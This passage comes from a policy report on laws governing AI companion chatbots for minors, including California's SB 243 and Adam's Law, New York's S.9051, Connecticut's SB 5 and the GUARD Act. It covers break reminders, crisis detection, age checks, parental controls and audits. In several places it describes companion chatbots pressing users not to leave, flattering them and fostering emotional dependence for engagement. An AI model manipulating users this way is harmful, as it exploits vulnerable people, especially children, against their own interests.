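When an operator knows a user is a minor, SB 243 requires it to remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. The draft rules on human-like AI services that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 set the interval at two hours and covered adults too.

Few people chat long enough to see SB 243's three-hour reminder, since most of the companion users Liu and colleagues surveyed reported sessions of half an hour or less. The law also doesn't define when an interaction stops "continuing", so a teenager who chats for two hours, eats dinner and chats for two more might see no reminder.

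Adam's Law replaces the reminder with time limits. By default, a child can chat for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change this. A timer is easy to build, and unlike a reminder, it can't be dismissed with a tap. But the daily limit covers only one operator's chatbots, so a child who runs out of time with Doyle can open another operator's app.

The companion's replies can undermine a reminder. If a user decides to stop and Doyle says he has one more thing to tell them, many people will stay to hear it. Adam's Law therefore requires reasonable measures to keep a chatbot from discouraging children from taking breaks or suggesting that they need to return often. Neither of California's laws gives adults this protection.

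### Crisis detection and referral

New York was the first of these states to require a crisis protocol. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* requires reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm in what users write and to refer those users to a crisis service. The law took effect on November 5, 2025, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. SB 243 also requires referrals, and operators must publish details of their protocol and try to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. Connecticut will require much the same from January.

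A typical system runs a second model that reads the user's latest messages. If that model detects a risk, the software shows a helpline number and may stop the role-play. Operators in California must use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thoughts, which the law firm ZwillGen takes to mean that a simple keyword filter won't be enough. Such a filter would miss "I won't be around next week, Doyle" because it contains no alarming word.

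A more sensitive detector catches more of these messages but raises more false alarms. Suppose 0.15% of a million users show explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week, the share OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT. Suppose also that a detector catches 90% of those users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

- Users at risk whom it flags: 1,500 × 0.9 = 1,350
- Other users whom it flags: 998,500 × 0.01 = 9,985

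Only about 12% of the flagged users would be at risk. That is acceptable if they only see a helpline number, but much less so if the company contacts their parents. Adam's Law reflects this difference by requiring an operator to go beyond a referral only if it determines that a threat is credible and imminent. The operator must then either notify a linked parent, unless that could put the child in serious danger, or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line.

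It is doubtful that companions comply. In the 2026 test from Singapore, Replika and the Character.AI characters rarely referred users to crisis help, months after the New York and California laws took effect. This doesn't prove a violation, because companies may apply those laws only to users in those states. General assistants did far better in the same test, so improvement is technically possible.

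The wording of a referral also matters. In 2019 Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock reported a randomised trial on Koko, an online peer-support service. Some users in crisis got a standard referral, while others also got a short exchange about common worries, such as what happens on a call. The second group was 23% more likely to report having used a crisis service. Either version would satisfy the current laws.

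### Limits on sexual and manipulative replies

The rules on what a companion chatbot may write to adults are loose. SB 243 doesn't restrict sexual role-play between adults and fictional characters. The EU AI Act bans manipulative techniques and the exploitation of people's age or disability, but only if they are likely to cause significant harm, which is hard to show for a message that presses a user not to leave. China's draft went further by barring companies from making emotional dependence or the replacement of social contact a design goal.

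The new protections for minors are far more detailed. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve unsafe features, and Adam's Law lists fourteen kinds of reply that operators must take reasonable measures to prevent. The two laws would apply quite differently to Doyle if he were talking to a 15-year-old.

| What Doyle does | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions his thirty years on the ferry | Prohibited, because he is a fictional character presented as human | Barred if it amounts to claiming that the chatbot is human |
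| Complains about the ticket machine | Prohibited if framed as his personal opinion | Allowed |
| Asks about a family quarrel the user described yesterday | Prohibited, because the personal information is over 12 hours old | Memory between chats is off by default |
| Flirts | Prohibited if it implies a personal relationship | Barred as simulated romantic interest |
| Praises a poem too warmly | Prohibited as flattery | Barred if out of proportion |

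New York's law therefore comes close to banning character chat for minors, though it doesn't use those words. Its definition includes any generative AI that holds an ongoing conversation, so it also covers ordinary assistants. An assistant that tells a student which of two essay openings it prefers could break the law.

The laws also differ in how they treat mistakes. California requires reasonable measures, so an operator that tests carefully and still has an occasional failure may have complied. New York prohibits features that produce the listed replies "at any point" in an interaction. A language model's output is partly random, so no operator can guarantee that it will never produce one. If one reply in 10,000 broke the rules, a service that sent minors a million replies would commit 100 violations, and at up to $25,000 each, the penalties could reach $2.5 million.

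Safety instructions can substantially reduce some of these behaviours, as they did for emotional dependence in the SAFE-Teen tests. Rules against flattery will be harder to apply because flattery is hard to tell from ordinary tact. California's standard, which targets praise that is out of proportion to the context, at least allows tact.

### How many people age checks misjudge

All the protections for minors depend on knowing which users are minors, and the weakest way to find out is to ask them. Luka, the maker of Replika, once claimed to exclude minors but had no working age check, which was one reason Italy's data protection authority fined it 5 million euros in 2025. The authority also found that Luka had no valid legal basis for processing users' data, and that the age checks it added after a 2023 order were still inadequate.

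California will rely mainly on a signal from the user's device. The person who sets up a phone or computer enters the user's age, and the operating system or app store passes an age bracket to each app, so the operator doesn't need to see a passport or a face. The signal will be wrong if that person enters the wrong age, and a child who borrows a parent's tablet will be identified as an adult.

New York lets operators rely on a user's stated age only when the user claims to be a minor. Operators must offer more than one other way to check age, including one that doesn't require government ID or that keeps the user anonymous to the operator. They must delete the information collected for the check immediately afterward.

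One such method estimates age from a selfie. In a 2024 evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the best algorithm was off by an average of 3.1 years on a large set of visa photos. If the errors follow a bell curve centered on zero, their standard deviation is about 3.9 years, which can be used to estimate how many people would pass an age check.

| True age | Pass if they must look 18 | Pass if they must look 25 |
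|---|---|---|
| 13 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 16 | 30% | 1% |
| 20 | 70% | 10% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 90% |

When age is estimated from a photo and the cut-off is 18, three in ten 16-year-olds get in and three in ten 20-year-olds are turned away. Raising the cut-off to 25 keeps out nearly all 16-year-olds, but nine in ten 20-year-olds must then prove their age another way. These figures are rough, because accuracy varies with age, sex and photo quality, and some newer systems do better with teenagers.

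Companies can also estimate age from behaviour, such as what users write about and when they are online. Suppose one in ten users is a minor, and a model detects 90% of the minors but misclassifies 5% of the adults. Among 1,000 users, it would find 90 minors, miss 10 and wrongly flag 45 adults. Those adults, a third of everyone flagged, would have to submit a selfie or an ID to get their companion back.

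Adam's Law lets operators skip age checks if they give everyone the protections for children. Few companion services are likely to choose this, because their adult users would lose romance, long-term chatbot memory and sessions longer than an hour.

### Closing chat to minors

Character.AI announced on October 29, 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18, and it completed the change by November 25. To identify minors, it used its own model, which estimates age from a user's activity, along with checks by outside companies such as Persona. Users the model classified as minors could appeal with a selfie or an ID.

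The company replaced chat for teenagers with Stories, interactive fiction in which they pick characters and a premise and then choose what happens next. Choosing from a menu gives teenagers little opportunity to confide in a character or be encouraged by it to do so, but it also removes most of what drew people to the service.

Little is known about where the teenagers went. Character.AI's monthly users fell from about 20 million in 2025 to 12 million in 2026. About one in ten of its American accounts belongs to a known minor. If the same was true of the 20 million monthly users, the ban would account for about two million of the eight million users lost. The rest of the fall must come from minors who had registered as adults, adults who disliked the checks or the filters, or unrelated causes.

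Age checks on pornography sites suggest that restricting one chatbot may send teenagers to others. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang et al., 2025) compared American states that introduced such checks with similar states that hadn't. Searches for the largest site that complied with the laws fell by 51%, while searches for a large site that didn't comply rose by 48%. The data can't separate adults from minors, and a bond with a particular character is harder to replace than a video. But Character.AI's teenagers had many alternatives, including ChatGPT, which most of them probably already used.

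An industry-wide ban would leave minors with fewer alternatives. The U.S. Congress' *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026), known as the GUARD Act, would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors nationwide. It would also create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urge them to harm themselves, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from the senator's office. A chatbot would also have to tell users of all ages that it is neither human nor a qualified professional.

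The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on April 30, 2026. It moved to the full Senate's calendar on May 11, and the tracking site Bill Sponsor listed no floor vote at that point. In August, other child-safety proposals, some of them about chatbots, advanced in the Senate. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that these proposals conflict with a package the House has already passed, which several senators consider toothless. In late October, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI.

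The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues that Connecticut's SB 5 may in effect ban minors from using chatbots, because the act seems to cover every general chatbot available to consumers and nobody can reliably prevent a language model from producing certain replies. Connecticut's governor signed the act on May 27 (Connecticut General Assembly, *SB 0005*, 2026), and companies must comply with its rules on companions by January 1, 2027 (Faegre Drinker, 2026). If DLA Piper is right, some companies will start to exclude minors in Connecticut around then.

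### Parental controls

*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) favors parental controls and targeted safeguards over age verification and blanket bans, which it criticizes as ineffective methods copied from social media policy. Parents know their own children, and a quiet 16-year-old who writes fantasy stories with Doyle may need different limits from one who has stopped seeing friends.

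The main problem with parental controls is that few parents use them. Snap's chief executive told the US Senate in January 2024 that about 400,000 of the roughly 20 million American teenagers on Snapchat, or 2%, had accounts linked to a parent's. Teenagers with the least support at home are probably also the least likely to have a linked account.

Adam's Law deals with this by making the protective settings the default. Memory between conversations and push notifications are off, and the time limits apply. Nobody can change these settings unless a parent links an account, so a child whose parent does nothing keeps them. Parents can loosen the settings or block a child under 16 entirely. Users aged 16 and 17 can have some memory if the operator adds safeguards that stop it from reviving risky subjects.

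A child who wants more time has an incentive to pretend to be the parent, or to enter a false age when setting up a phone. The law also requires operators to stop chatbots from encouraging children to get around the controls, but that doesn't help if a child gets the idea without the chatbot's help. China's draft relied on parents even more. Minors would need a guardian's consent to use chatbots for emotional companionship, and guardians could block particular characters and see a summary of the child's use.

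### Duties to report and to be audited

From July 1, 2027, SB 243 requires operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they made and what protocols they follow. The state will publish the data. The number of referrals is hard to interpret on its own, because a service that made 10,000 might have caught nearly every user in danger or missed four out of five. The crisis detector's failure rate on a standard set of test conversations would be more useful.

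Adam's Law requires operators to assess a new or substantially changed companion's risks to children before releasing it, and to describe how they tested for those risks. Outside auditors must later check compliance, with the first audits due by 2029. Full reports stay confidential, but operators must publish a summary.

Until 2032, the audits don't apply to operators with annual revenue under $500 million, which leaves out most companion companies. Character.AI and Chai have both earned far less than that. The law will require audits of companies such as Meta and OpenAI, if they let minors use their chatbots, but exempt the dedicated companion services that did worst in the crisis tests. These small services still have to assess their own risks. An audit could cost a two-person company more than it earns, but a cheaper, standard test for small operators would close some of this gap in coverage.

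Regulators can also demand information. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children, approve characters and make money from engagement. The orders went to Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, but not to the makers of Replika, Talkie and Chai. The commission used a power meant for studying an industry, which requires companies to answer but doesn't penalise them for what the answers reveal. If the answers suggest that a company broke the law, the commission can open a separate investigation. The questions about engagement are particularly valuable because only the companies know what their reward models are trained to favour.

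### Can rules reach a hobbyist?

Almost none of these rules apply to someone who downloads an open-weight model and talks to Doyle at home. California and New York regulate people who provide a companion to users, and the EU AI Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal activities. Enforcing a crisis protocol on a private computer would require monitoring what people write at home, and few people would accept that.

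This changes when the hobbyist puts Doyle on a website. SB 243 applies to any "person" who makes a companion platform available in California, with no minimum number of users, and New York's definition of an operator also includes individuals. A student with 100 users has the same basic duty as Meta to detect a crisis. The student may not know about this duty, and a regulator is unlikely to find the site before somebody gets hurt.

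Rules are easier to apply to small services through the businesses those services depend on. Apple has removed companion apps from its store, payment companies can refuse to serve a site, and companies that rent out models can cut off access. OpenAI cut off Project December's access without any law requiring it. Regulators could encourage the makers of popular free software to include a crisis detector that is on by default. A determined operator could remove it, but most people leave default settings alone.

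A service abroad that takes cryptocurrency and runs its own open-weight model can ignore all of this. The laws will therefore work best on large, well-known companies, which have most of the users. Some of the people most at risk may still end up on small services, especially if stricter rules push them there.

### Free speech, privacy and access

Opponents of these laws argue that a chatbot's replies are speech, which the First Amendment protects. The federal government may take their side. Nelson Mullins describes a December 2025 executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, partly on free-speech grounds. The order also proposed federal legislation to override state AI laws but exempted child-safety laws from that proposal, so these laws may not be the first ones challenged.

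The free-speech objection is stronger against some measures than others. The Supreme Court upheld age checks for pornography sites in 2025, which supports limits on sexual chat with minors. But in 2011 it struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to children, because fiction doesn't lose its protection when it is interactive. New York's ban on humanlike fictional characters and chatbot opinions looks vulnerable for the same reason. Defenders can reply that these rules regulate how a product behaves towards a child, not the ideas it expresses. The judge in the Garcia case was open to that distinction, but no higher court has settled the question for companion chatbots.

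Privacy advocates object that age checks make adults identify themselves before having very private conversations. The risk is real, as Discord, a messaging service, showed in October 2025 when it disclosed that hackers might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' government IDs, many of which people had submitted to prove their age. New York requires companies to delete the evidence of age immediately, which reduces the risk if they comply. California's device signal avoids most of the risk by collecting less information, but it is easier to fool. That seems a reasonable trade for companion chatbots, provided operators also act when a user's messages make it obvious that the user is 13.

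One objection to strict rules is that they will deprive young people of something useful. When Governor Newsom vetoed California's *AB 1064* (2025), he warned that it could amount to a ban on minors' use of these tools, because it would have prohibited any companion foreseeably capable of certain harms. The Business Council makes the same objection to New York's law in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*. Civil liberties groups consider the GUARD Act's language too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*.

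Supporters answer that a child doesn't need a chatbot with feelings to get help with algebra. New York exempts research and technical tools, but only if they can't respond on other subjects, so most general assistants don't qualify. The objection therefore has some force against New York's wording, but less against Adam's Law, which lets minors keep using chatbots and explicitly allows age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying. Under that law, a teenager who is afraid to talk to anyone at home could still ask a chatbot for help, though not a companion that encourages the teenager to rely on it.
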